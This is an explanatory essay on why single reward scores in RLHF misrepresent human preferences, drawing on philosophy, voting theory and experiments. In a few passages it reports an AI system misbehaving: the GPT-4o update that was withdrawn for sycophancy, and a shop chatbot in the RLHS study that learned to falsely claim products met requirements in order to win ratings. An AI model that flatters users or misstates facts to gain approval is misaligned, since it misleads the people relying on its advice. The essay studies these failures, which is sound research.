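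A reward model will produce scores for the poems anyway. Suppose annotators split evenly between A and B, 95% prefer A+ to A, and 52% prefer A+ to B. With the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit predicts that 35% prefer A to B, 80% prefer A+ to A, and 67% prefer A+ to B. Each prediction is off by about 15 percentage points, and more votes in the same proportions would not reduce the error. Still, such votes would not prove that the poems are incomparable. People easily spot a repaired line when comparing two versions of the same poem, but may overlook it when comparing the poem with a quite different one.

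Philosophers also dispute the argument itself. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) discusses two rival explanations, ignorance and vagueness. One of the careers may be better, or they may be exactly equal, without anyone being able to tell. Or "better" may be vague in the way "bald" is, so that in borderline cases it is neither true nor false that one career is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness.

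Chang replies in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that hard cases and vague cases behave differently when someone settles them by decree. If it is vague whether a man is bald, people can agree to call him bald, and nothing remains to be found out. If someone arbitrarily declares investment banking a better career than interior design, the question of how the careers compare is as open as before. Defenders of the vagueness view have attributed this sense of openness to the anxiety of important decisions. Chang answers with the example of a teacher who has to say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. Little depends on the choice, yet the question stays open. This is a fair answer to the point about anxiety, but it relies on the intuition that the question is still open, which a determined opponent can reject.

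Chang holds that such options may be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. The careers would then be comparable, but a single score still could not represent this relation, because one number can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another.

Whether a reward model's score can be correct depends on which explanation is right. If people simply don't know which option is better, a correct score exists but annotators cannot identify it. If "better" is vague, several complete rankings are equally acceptable, and the score can follow any of them. Only incomparability or parity makes every possible score wrong about at least one pair of options.

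Even then, the damage may be limited. On one account of rational choice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the economist Amartya Sen, people may choose any option that is not worse than another, so a policy that offers either funeral poem gives an acceptable answer. Someone who finds law and music incomparable might also swap a musical career for a slightly worse legal one, then swap that for a slightly worse musical one, and end up worse off even though each choice seemed permissible. A fixed score prevents this kind of decline, because the system always moves to the option with the higher score. But the system still gets the comparison wrong, since it must treat some small improvement as decisive when people do not.

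According to the encyclopedia entry, having several basic values does not guarantee incomparable options. The entry also reports Chang's suggestion that even a single value might allow incomparable options if it comes in different qualities. Spizzirri's objection that liberty and equality have no common measure therefore needs support from cases like Raz's, in addition to the fact that the two values differ.

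### A rule that no benefit may outweigh

Some people hold that certain acts are wrong whatever the benefit. The deduction of 11 points respected such a priority when the outcomes were certain. It fails once chance comes in. Suppose that answering a question brings a benefit of 1, that the answer has a probability p of causing a violation with a penalty of L, and that refusing scores 0. Then

expected score of answering = 1 − pL

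which is positive whenever p is below 1/L. With a penalty of a million, answering wins as soon as the chance of a violation falls below one in a million. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero. An infinite penalty is no better, because every option with any chance of a violation then scores minus infinity, and training can no longer tell a chance of one in a billion from a certainty.

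Absolute priority breaks the continuity axiom. A useful answer is better than a refusal, but a gamble between the useful answer and a violation is worse than a refusal, however small the chance of the violation.

Taken literally, though, absolute priority means that helpfulness counts only between policies with exactly the same chance of a violation. A language model normally leaves at least a tiny probability on bad responses, and harmless-looking information can help someone do harm. A policy that refused almost everything could therefore beat a useful one because its chance of a violation was one in a billion lower. Few people would accept that, and a defender of single scores can reasonably say that they really want a very large penalty for violations.

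A more realistic goal is to make a model as helpful as possible while keeping its violation rate within a limit. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward cannot express this goal either, except in special cases, such as when every policy meets the limit. Suppose a candid style of answer has a helpfulness of 10 and causes violations 2% of the time, while a cautious style has a helpfulness of 4 and causes none. If the limit is 1%, the best permitted policy uses each style half the time, for an average helpfulness of 7. With a penalty below 300 per violation, the candid style alone has the highest expected score, but it breaks the limit. With a penalty above 300, the cautious style alone scores highest. At exactly 300, both styles and every mixture of them have the same expected score, including mixtures that break the limit.

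### Goals about many answers together

The failure in that example is general. For a given prompt x, the expected reward of a policy π is

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y)

where the sum runs over all responses y. This is a weighted average, with the policy's probabilities as the weights, and no average is larger than its largest item. A mixture of responses therefore never scores above the best response in it.

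Yet people sometimes want a mixture for its own sake. Suppose many users ask for a short story about a surgeon, and a developer wants about half of the surgeons to be women. A story about a man or a woman is fine on its own. If stories about men and women score the same, every proportion earns the same average reward, including all men. If one kind scores higher, the policy that maximizes reward writes only that kind. The developer's goal violates the independence axiom, because the developer is indifferent between the two stories but prefers a coin toss between them to either one.

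Skalse and Abate prove a broader result for systems with several objectives, each averaged over what the policy does. A single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on those averages only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. In the earlier example of three responses marked for accuracy and kindness, suppose the goal is to make the lower of the two averages as high as possible. Tossing a coin between the lopsided responses gives an average of 5 on both, which beats the balanced response with its 4 and 4. No score for individual responses can rank the coin toss above both of its components. That limit matters little here, because the coin toss would give every user a response with either no accuracy or no kindness, and a score based on each response's lower mark seems a better goal. It matters more in the surgeons example, where the goal is balance across answers.

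The KL penalty complicates the argument, because it makes the full RLHF objective non-linear. The policy that maximises the full objective has probabilities proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the starting model. Mixtures can now win. But if the scores are equal, the policy keeps the proportions of the starting model, so a model that began with 90% male surgeons ends with 90%. To reach one half, the developer would have to score stories about women higher by β × ln 9, or 0.22 when β is 0.1. In fact some set of scores will produce any desired mixture of responses that the starting model can write. So linearity does not prove that RLHF cannot reach a balance.

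It does show that the scores would have to change their meaning. An extra 0.22 for stories about women would correct the habits of one starting model, rather than mean that those stories are better, and a different model would need a different correction. Annotators who compare single stories and find them equally good would never produce this gap, because their votes would split evenly and the gap would be zero. A more direct solution is to score a whole batch of stories together, so that the score can depend on the batch's balance.

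### Several good answers and no best one

Some philosophers, known as satisficers, think that choosing an option because it is good enough can be justified even when a better one is available. A single score can represent this view. For example, there are thousands of good ways to write a thank-you note, and the score can give 1 to every acceptable note and 0 to the rest.

The way developers obtain scores makes such ties unlikely. If 51% of annotators prefer note A to note B, their Bradley–Terry scores differ by 0.04. Without a KL penalty, the best policy never produces B. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the odds of A over B are 1.5 times those of the starting model, and with β at 0.01 they are 55 times as high. The rating scale also matters. Lambert contrasts five-point scales, which let annotators rate two responses about the same, with the eight-point scale used for early Claude models,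 which had no midpoint and so made annotators favor one response. Allowing ties helps only if developers keep them in the training data.

A harder case arises when a response is acceptable only in combination with others. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task as a set of acceptable policies and ask whether some Markov reward makes exactly those policies best. One of their counterexamples has two situations and two actions, and can be restated in terms of spelling. Suppose a model answers two separate prompts and may use British spelling in both or American spelling in both, but may not mix them. Each policy's total is the sum of its two scores. The two consistent policies together contain the same four responses as the two mixed ones, so each pair has the same combined total. The consistent policies therefore cannot both score higher than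 both mixed ones.

Such cases are common in small artificial environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. The more the acceptable policies differed, the fewer sets a reward could express. The tasks were random and had only a handful of states, so the results can't be used to estimate how often real goals for a chatbot have this structure.

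Separate scores for separate responses cannot express the original instruction, that either spelling will do as long as the model uses it consistently. A developer can often avoid this problem by choosing one acceptable pattern. Skalse and Abate show that for any single policy that always does the same thing in the same situation, some Markov reward makes that policy the best. A developer who is content with American spelling everywhere can therefore reward it. Scoring both responses as one document would also work.

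## Judgements that depend on context the reward model does not see

A reward model scores a prompt and a response together, so the same joke can score high after a request for a wedding toast and low after a question about chest pain. A single score can therefore reflect values that depend on context, provided that the context is in the text. Problems arise when annotators base their judgements on something the text leaves out.

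*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects an annotator's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. The paper identifies four sources. Annotators may know a fact that the reward model never receives, such as the date of the comparison. Developers may merge comparisons that annotators made using different criteria. Annotators may want different things, and the data does not record who made which choice. People also make mistakes, and the data does not record why.

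Let u(a, z) be the value of response a in hidden context z. The reward model must assign a the same score for every z. More comparisons give a more exact estimate of how often a is preferred across contexts, but they never show which z led to a particular choice. Better training can correct a model that fails to use context in the prompt, such as a statement that the user is nine years old. But if the prompt does not mention age, identical inputs come with opposite choices, and even a perfect model can only predict how often each response is chosen.

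### The student-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps American students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which is government aid for low-income students. Most of the users come from wealthier families and would rather read something else. A chatbot trained on their answers learns to leave the grant out, and the poorer students lose advice they need to afford college.

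Suppose that 80% of the users are wealthier and lose 1 unit of value by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units. The average effect of including the information is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2

Yet 80% of users prefer the response that omits the information. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this preference into a score gap of ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, for including it. If the poorer students gained 1,000 units instead of 10, the average effect would rise to +199.2, but the score gap would still be −1.39. Collecting ten million votes instead of a hundred would not change the gap either. But if each prompt stated the family's income, the reward model could learn to score the information high for poorer students and low for the others.

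The example depends on the average effect being the right standard, which is open to dispute. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that it could be dangerous to cater to whichever minority has the most extreme preferences.

### What comparisons cannot recover

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of a response from these votes. Their proof needs only two responses, A and B. Response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, half the people gain 3 from B and half lose 1, so B is worth +1 on average. In another, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so B is worth −1 on average. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so even unlimited comparisons cannot distinguish them. Any method must therefore produce the same ranking for both, and that ranking is wrong for at least one of them.

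They also prove that comparisons recover the correct order if hidden context shifts the value of every response away from its average in the same random way, independently for each response, and if even a small advantage in average value is enough to tip some comparisons. Ordinary carelessness might come close to meeting these conditions. The student-aid case does not meet them, because the value of the grant information is either 2.2 below its average or 8.8 above it, while leaving the information out is worth 0 to everybody.

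Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that comparisons alone cannot systematically identify the model people like best, because they do not show whether fixing a factual error in one response matters more than improving the style of another. They propose asking people how much they would pay for the better response, and they released 25,000 such judgements. Models trained with this information did better on standard tests than models trained on comparisons alone. But money is an awkward measure in the student-aid case, because the students who most need the information have the least to spend.

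A developer can also ask the same person the same question several times. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) assumes that each person's answers vary as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, so someone with a weak preference changes their answer more often than someone with a strong one. Under that assumption, a student who loses 1 unit from the grant information still chooses it 27% of the time, and a student who gains 10 almost always chooses it. The information then wins about 42% of all comparisons, so it still loses overall. But repeated answers reveal how often each student chooses the information, and therefore how much that student gains or loses from it. A developer can then average these gains and losses across students.

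Aiyer and Shao show that the number of repeats needed per person and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value that the ranking must get right. But few people answer that often. In one dataset they cite from LM Arena, a public website where users compare the responses of different models, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

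The result also depends on Aiyer and Shao's limits on how strong a preference can be. Without those limits, the student who gains 10 would choose against the information about once in 22,000 answers, too rarely for anyone to measure. If people always choose what is better for them, as in the proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues, repeating the question adds nothing.

Asking annotators the same question again can also help show why they disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that a 50–50 vote fits three situations. Everyone may be choosing at random, two camps may hold firm and opposite views, or nobody may have a preference but the form may force them to pick. When the question is repeated, only the firm camps give consistent answers. An option to abstain then separates people with no preference from those choosing at random. Averaging more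 votes makes sense for random error but not for two firm camps. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data built to match their theory, so it is not yet known how well it works when annotators remember their earlier answers.

### Differences that annotators overlook

Mistakes seem the most harmless source of hidden context, since random errors cancel out over many votes. But some differences between responses are consistently harder to notice than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes an annotator's choice by

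log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × Δ

where Δ is now the difference in value that the annotator would find after careful thought, β is the attention that the annotator gives to it, and η is a habit such as favouring the first response. Suppose there is no such habit. A value difference of 0.2 with full attention (β = 1) gives A 55% of the votes, and so does a difference of 4 with almost no attention (β = 0.05). The first could be a slightly warmer tone and the second a wrong dose buried in a long answer about medicine. The reward model learns a gap of 0.2 for both, and further votes only confirm the 55%.

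Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is the best of three responses, B the second and C the worst. A beats each of the others 60% of the time because its advantages are hard to see, while B beats C 88% of the time because C's faults are obvious. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the reward model puts B first, because standard training ranks responses by their average win rate, which is 64% for B and 60% for A. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training follows this voting rule, called the Borda count.

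Xing also examined real votes from Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena) and found circular patterns larger than chance would explain, which no set of single scores can reproduce. Both uneven attention and a mix of voters with different tastes can produce such patterns, so the finding doesn't show why single scores fit these votes imperfectly.

### An experiment with two criteria

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest of two responses in one part of the data, and the less harmful one in the other. At first the merged data caused little trouble, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to elicit bad behaviour, so a reward model could infer from the prompt which criterion applied, even without a label.

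To hide the criterion behind each comparison properly, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B, a small open language model, and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one.

The reward model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, but it was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful response. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, and the model trained on both did so in 25.1%. A harmful response that does what the user asked is often the more helpful one, and a single score has to combine helpfulness and harm without information about which criterion the annotator used.

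Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a spread of possible scores. In one version the reward model outputs an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the standardised gap into a probability. Ordinary comparisons contain some information about σ. For example, if a response beats terrible rivals only 60% of the time and still beats excellent ones 40% of the time, its value probably varies a great deal with something unseen. A second version outputs a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores.

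The spread can be used to estimate how much hidden context a dataset contains. Explained variance is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between responses' average scores. The rest comes from the spread around those averages. In the first version, explained variance was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the combined data. In the second, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The values differ so much between versions on the same data that their levels mean little, but in both versions explained variance fell when the criteria were mixed.

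The researchers also tried using the spread to rank responses cautiously. They scored each response at the value it should fall below only 1% of the time. A response that does well by one criterion and badly by the other has a wide spread, so this score is low.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
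| Average and standard deviation, read by the average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and standard deviation, read cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten score levels, read by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten score levels, read cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best result cut errors from 47 pairs to 25 but lowered helpfulness by two percentage points. Without the cautious reading, both versions did worse than the single score, so the improvement came from avoiding the worst case. This suits harmful requests but would not help the students. People differ about the grant information and its worst case is a loss of 1, so a cautious chatbot would leave it out.

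The formula also assumes that the scores of two responses vary independently, although the same annotator judges both by the same criterion. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal this correlation, and proposes asking people to choose the best of three responses.

Inferring the criterion from the prompt can also mislead a reward model. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns that users' unrecorded aims affect both what they ask and how they rate the responses. A reward model can then learn a rule such as "questions of this kind call for caution", which works for most people who ask them but fails for someone who asks for an unusual reason. The paper recommends deliberately varying people's aims when collecting data, because redesigning the reward model can only partly solve the problem.

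### Approval now and regret later

A person may also judge the same response differently over time. Someone who likes a chatbot's advice on Monday may follow it and regret it by Friday. In the student-aid case, a fifth of the votes did come from students who wanted the grant information. But annotators usually judge a response as soon as they have read it, so the data may contain no votes from people who know how the advice turned out. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) traces this practice of immediate judgement to the quick comparisons of video clips in early RLHF.

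In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which includes no measurements, OpenAI attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then immediately regretted it, with comments such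 as "it wasn't me". But most users who acted on a false belief that Claude had confirmed expressed no regret, so later approval is not a perfect standard either. Sharma and colleagues add that the high ratings may partly reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) isolate the effect of when judgements are made. They built a simulated shop in which a chatbot has the details of each product and the customer has to ask for them. They trained one chatbot on judgements made straight after the conversation, and another on judgements made after a simulated purchase had revealed whether the product met the customer's requirement, a method they call hindsight simulation. A larger language model simulated the customer and made the judgements for both chatbots. They then recruited 200 people, gave them requirements such as a screen with 8K resolution,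 and assigned each person to one of the chatbots. Participants rated the service before and after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

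True utility was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scored 1. The regret rate came from buyers' decisions to keep or return the product.

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost the same. A developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served people far better. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback had learned to claim that products met requirements when they did not. Feedback given in hindsight removes the reward for such claims, because the simulated product stays the same whatever the chatbot writes about it. Liang and colleagues say this is why the simulation can help even when it is inaccurate.

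Participants in this study learned the outcome, a single fact, within the same session. No current simulation can predict with much confidence the consequences of changing careers or ending a marriage, and Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of consequences would need a more adaptive method. The study is also weak evidence against single scores themselves. Both chatbots learned by direct preference optimisation, which gives each response one implicit score, and the results improved because of when the judgement was made.

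### Adding the context to the prompt

One remedy is to supply the missing facts. Users can write longer prompts, a chatbot can ask questions or keep a profile, and a personalised reward model can learn from a user's earlier choices. This works well for the student-aid problem, where one sentence about family income would be enough.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it helps to include more personal context in prompts. The researchers collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used another language model to rate its safety from 1 to 7. For highly vulnerable users, the average rating was about 5 when the judge knew nothing about the user and about 3 when it had the user's profile. When prompts included up to five personal facts, the rating from the judge with the profile rose to almost 4, still about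 a point below the rating from the judge without it. On health questions, this gap was not simply due to users mentioning the wrong facts, since the five they said they would most likely disclose overlapped almost completely with the five that professionals considered most relevant. The researchers did not check the judge against human experts, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

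*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) found a similar pattern in real conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The judge, again a language model, rated the safety of 5,657 health conversations with and without a profile drawn from each user's earlier chats. In every country, about a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk without the profile were rated high-risk with it. Between 6% and 10% of those rated high-risk without it changed to low-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, because exercise or fasting that is safe for most people can be dangerous after surgery or for someone with an eating disorder. The results are the model's ratings of risk, not records of actual injuries.

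In the high-risk cases that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually disclosed the important fact, in the same conversation or an earlier one. ChatGPT adapted its tone and content to the user but did not add the necessary warnings. Where the fact was in the text that the model received, the model used it badly, so better training could help. Longer prompts are therefore not enough by themselves. Annotators have to consider the added facts when they judge responses, or the reward model will not learn why those facts matter, and an annotator in good health may not know what a diabetic user needs to be told.

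Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that using profiles to protect users also means reading and keeping more of their private information. They suggest profiles that expire or stay on the user's device.

Some context cannot go into any prompt because nobody has it yet. A user cannot mention an undiagnosed allergy or describe how a decision will look in ten years. Other gaps remain even when the facts are known. If students state their income, the reward model can identify which of them want information about grants, but comparisons still do not show how much they would gain from it. A developer needs to know that when choosing what to tell users who disclose nothing. If a school sends one answer to all parents, a complete profile of every parent would still not determine whose wishes the answer should follow.

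## What a single score does with disagreement between people

Annotators often disagree, but a reward model gives each response only one number, so every score depends on whose wishes count. Casper and colleagues collected agreement rates of 63% to 77%, though these come from work on older models with fairly small teams, and agreement depends heavily on the task.

An agreement rate also reveals little about the kind of disagreement behind it. If a share p of annotators prefers one response, two annotators picked at random agree with probability

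p² + (1 − p)²

The InstructGPT annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. That rate fits an 84–16 split on every pair of responses, but it fits equally well if annotators are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. The 84–16 split could itself arise because all annotators share one view but make mistakes 16% of the time, or because 16% of them hold a different view and nobody makes mistakes.

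Asking each person a second question helps to tell error from real dispute, even if it differs from the first. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how many people hold each kind of preference. For example, annotators might choose between a warm and a brief reply to each of two prompts, with both votes split evenly. If everyone chose at random, about 25% would pick the warm reply both times, compared with 50% if half the annotators always preferred warmth and half never did. A developer can see the difference only if the data records who made each choice. Response times can also indicate how strongly people feel.

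### The voting rule inside the loss

An aggregation rule turns many people's judgements into one ranking. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that loss functions act as aggregation rules, and that machine learning systems often apply such rules without anyone examining the values built into them. The standard reward-model loss implicitly applies the Borda count, which ranks responses by average win rate.

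The proof is short. Give every response its own free score, and assume unlimited comparisons in which each response meets opponents drawn from the same pool. When a developer raises the score of response y slightly, the loss changes in proportion to the average win rate that the scores predict for y, minus its actual average win rate. At the best fit this difference must be zero, so

Borda(y) = the average over opponents z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

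The right-hand side increases with r(y) and is the same function for every response, so ranking responses by score must give the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the result with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

| Colour | Votes against red | Votes against green | Votes against blue | Borda total |
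|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Red gets the highest score, although three of the five people (60%) prefer blue to red and a majority also prefers blue to the third option. The Bradley–Terry fit puts red 0.31 above blue, which implies that 58% of people prefer red to blue. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds that the model produces red rather than blue by about 21.

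The paper calls this outcome counterintuitive, but it can be defended because nobody ranks red last, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as rewarding broad acceptance rather than strong support. That is useful when one answer has to serve everybody, as with a public health notice, but for jokes or poems the rule can favour a bland response over a distinctive one that some people love and others dislike.

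The pull towards compromise is weaker than this description suggests, however. Suppose annotators rank three summaries of a dispute over a dam, one favouring the builders, one favouring the villagers and one balanced. If 51% rank the builders' version first and the villagers' version last, and 49% do the opposite, everyone puts the balanced summary second. The builders' version wins with a Borda total (the sum of its vote shares against the other summaries) of 1.02, ahead of 1.00 for the balanced summary and 0.98 for the villagers' version. The balanced summary wins only if the comparison also includes a weaker one, such as a vague summary that everyone ranks below the balanced one but above the version they oppose. The balanced summary then scores 2.00, against 1.53 for the builders' version and 1.47 for the villagers'.

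Adding near-copies to the pool can also change which option wins. If navy is added to the colour example and everyone ranks it just below blue, blue's total rises to 11 and red's only to 9, so blue now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Language models produce near-copies constantly, because many of their sampled responses paraphrase the same few answers. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, who give less weight to responses with many close neighbours and prove that adding a near-copy then barely changes the scores. This remedy still requires someone to define when two responses count as close.

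Reducing the votes on each pair to the majority's choice before training can also change the winner, though it looks like data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers do this. The reward model then follows another voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals each response beats by a majority. Blue beats two rivals, red beats one and green beats none, so blue comes first.

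Xiao and colleagues defend ordinary RLHF in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025). According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), they prove that RLHF respects majorities if a single person labels each comparison. Many developers could easily meet this condition, since one label per pair is the cheapest option. But one label is a poor guide to what most people want. In the colour example, most people prefer blue to red, but a person picked at random chooses red 40% of the time. A neural network also scores similar responses alike, so it blends the labels that different people gave to similar pairs, and this pooling is what leads to the Borda count.

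Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose the three people who want blue pretend to like red least and report the ranking blue, green, red. Red's total drops from 7 to 4, green's rises to 5, and blue wins with 6. Paid contractors have little motive to do this, but users of a public chatbot who care about a political topic might well have one, and they could coordinate.

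### Majorities that run in a circle

Another voting rule would have different faults. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and transitive ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone prefers A to B, it ranks A above B.
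- Its order of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B.
- No one person's ranking always prevails.

The Borda count fails the third condition. With only red and blue on offer, blue wins by three votes to two. Adding green, which everyone likes less than red, puts red first.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem and Amartya Sen's theorem about individual rights to RLHF. Sen showed that no rule for combining preferences can guarantee both unanimity, which means ranking one option above another whenever everyone prefers it, and that at least two people each have the final say over some choice that is their own business. Suppose a chatbot can swear with Ann only, with Ben only, or with neither. Ann would prefer neither, but would rather hear the swearing herself than expose Ben to it. Ben finds the idea of Ann hearing it funniest, would next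 like to hear it himself, and likes neither least. If each decides what happens in their own conversations, "neither" beats "Ann only" and "Ben only" beats "neither". Yet both prefer "Ann only" to "Ben only", so each option loses to another.

The theorems rule out a perfect rule, but they don't show how badly RLHF performs. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) argue that voting and RLHF differ in ways that affect what the classic results imply for RLHF. Halpern and colleagues consider the main differences to be that a reward model has to generalise beyond its data and that a flaw in its ranking matters only if it carries through to the policy. Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule receives only rankings. If developers can find out how strongly people feel, they can use rules that the theorem doesn't cover.

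A group's preferences can form a circle even without a clash of rights. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it.

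To match a two-thirds majority, the Bradley–Terry formula needs a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. Around the circle, the three gaps would have to add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. For any scores whatever,

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

so no scores can match the votes. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even vote on every pair. The policy then keeps the proportions of the starting model. Annotators with no preference at all would produce the same three equal scores, so nobody looking at the scores could tell that there was a two-thirds majority on every pair.

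Xing found more cycles in Chatbot Arena votes than chance would explain, though uneven attention could account for them as well as differing tastes. Dong and colleagues cite a proof by Liu and colleagues (2025) that the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of annotators grows.

If every ranking is equally likely, a cycle becomes almost certain only as the number of responses grows. Adding annotators is not enough. With three responses, the probability of a cycle is 5.6% for three annotators and levels off at about 8.8% as more join. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate groups of three, so with many annotators the chance that at least one group contains a cycle is about 60%. For 150 responses, it is about 99%.

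These figures also assume that every ranking is equally likely, which describes people with no tastes in common. At the other extreme, if people differ only in their ideal response length and each prefers whichever response is closer to it, majority preferences never form a cycle. Real annotators are somewhere between the two. A cycle among three poor responses also does no damage if the policy would never write any of them.

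### What a richer representation changes

A reward model can only give different scores to responses that it represents differently. Dong and colleagues use this fact to split the reward model's error into two parts. Let p be the actual share of annotators who prefer one response to another. Let p̃ be the same share after averaging over all pairs of responses that the representation cannot tell apart, and let q be the share that the scores predict. Then

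excess loss = average KL(p, p̃) + average KL(p̃, q)

where the excess loss is the loss beyond what a perfect forecaster of votes would have, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term, the embedding loss, measures the information that the representation throws away. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining votes are from anything that one set of scores could produce.

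In their example, two-thirds majorities rank three responses in a cycle. The responses differ in two yes-or-no features. The first response has only the first feature, the second has only the second, and the third has both. If the representation records only the first feature, the first and third responses look identical and must get the same score. If it records both, all three are distinct, but no set of scores fits the cycle. Adding the second feature therefore removes the embedding loss but introduces the agreement cost.

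To test this, Dong and colleagues used artificial data and three real datasets, covering joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human judgements of chatbot conversations. They turned the items into lists of numbers with standard text encoders, then varied how many dimensions the reward model could use. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Direct preference optimisation produced the same pattern. Only one of the real datasets involved chatbots, so the experiments are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is in commercial reward models.

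They also conclude that a richer representation can make the total error worse, which is harder to accept because a scoring function can ignore any detail in its representation. Extra detail therefore cannot raise the total error of the best-fitting scores. In the example with three responses, the total is the same with one feature as with two, about 0.057 per comparison. Their theorem proves that a lower limit on the error can rise as detail increases, but the error itself can stay above that limit without rising. They also report that the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. Imperfect fitting probably explains this, because they fitted the scores by gradient descent, which improves a fit step by step and may stop short of the best one.

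The split into two parts is still sound. A developer can reduce the embedding loss by building the reward model from a more capable language model, but greater capability cannot remove the agreement cost, which comes from the votes and from the decision to give each response one score.

### Unanimous preferences that training reverses

When everyone prefers response A to response B, it seems that A should score higher, and the Borda count guarantees this. Anyone who prefers B to a third response also prefers A to it, so people prefer A to any other response at least as often as they prefer B to it. But the guarantee relies on being able to set each response's score independently, and a real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters.

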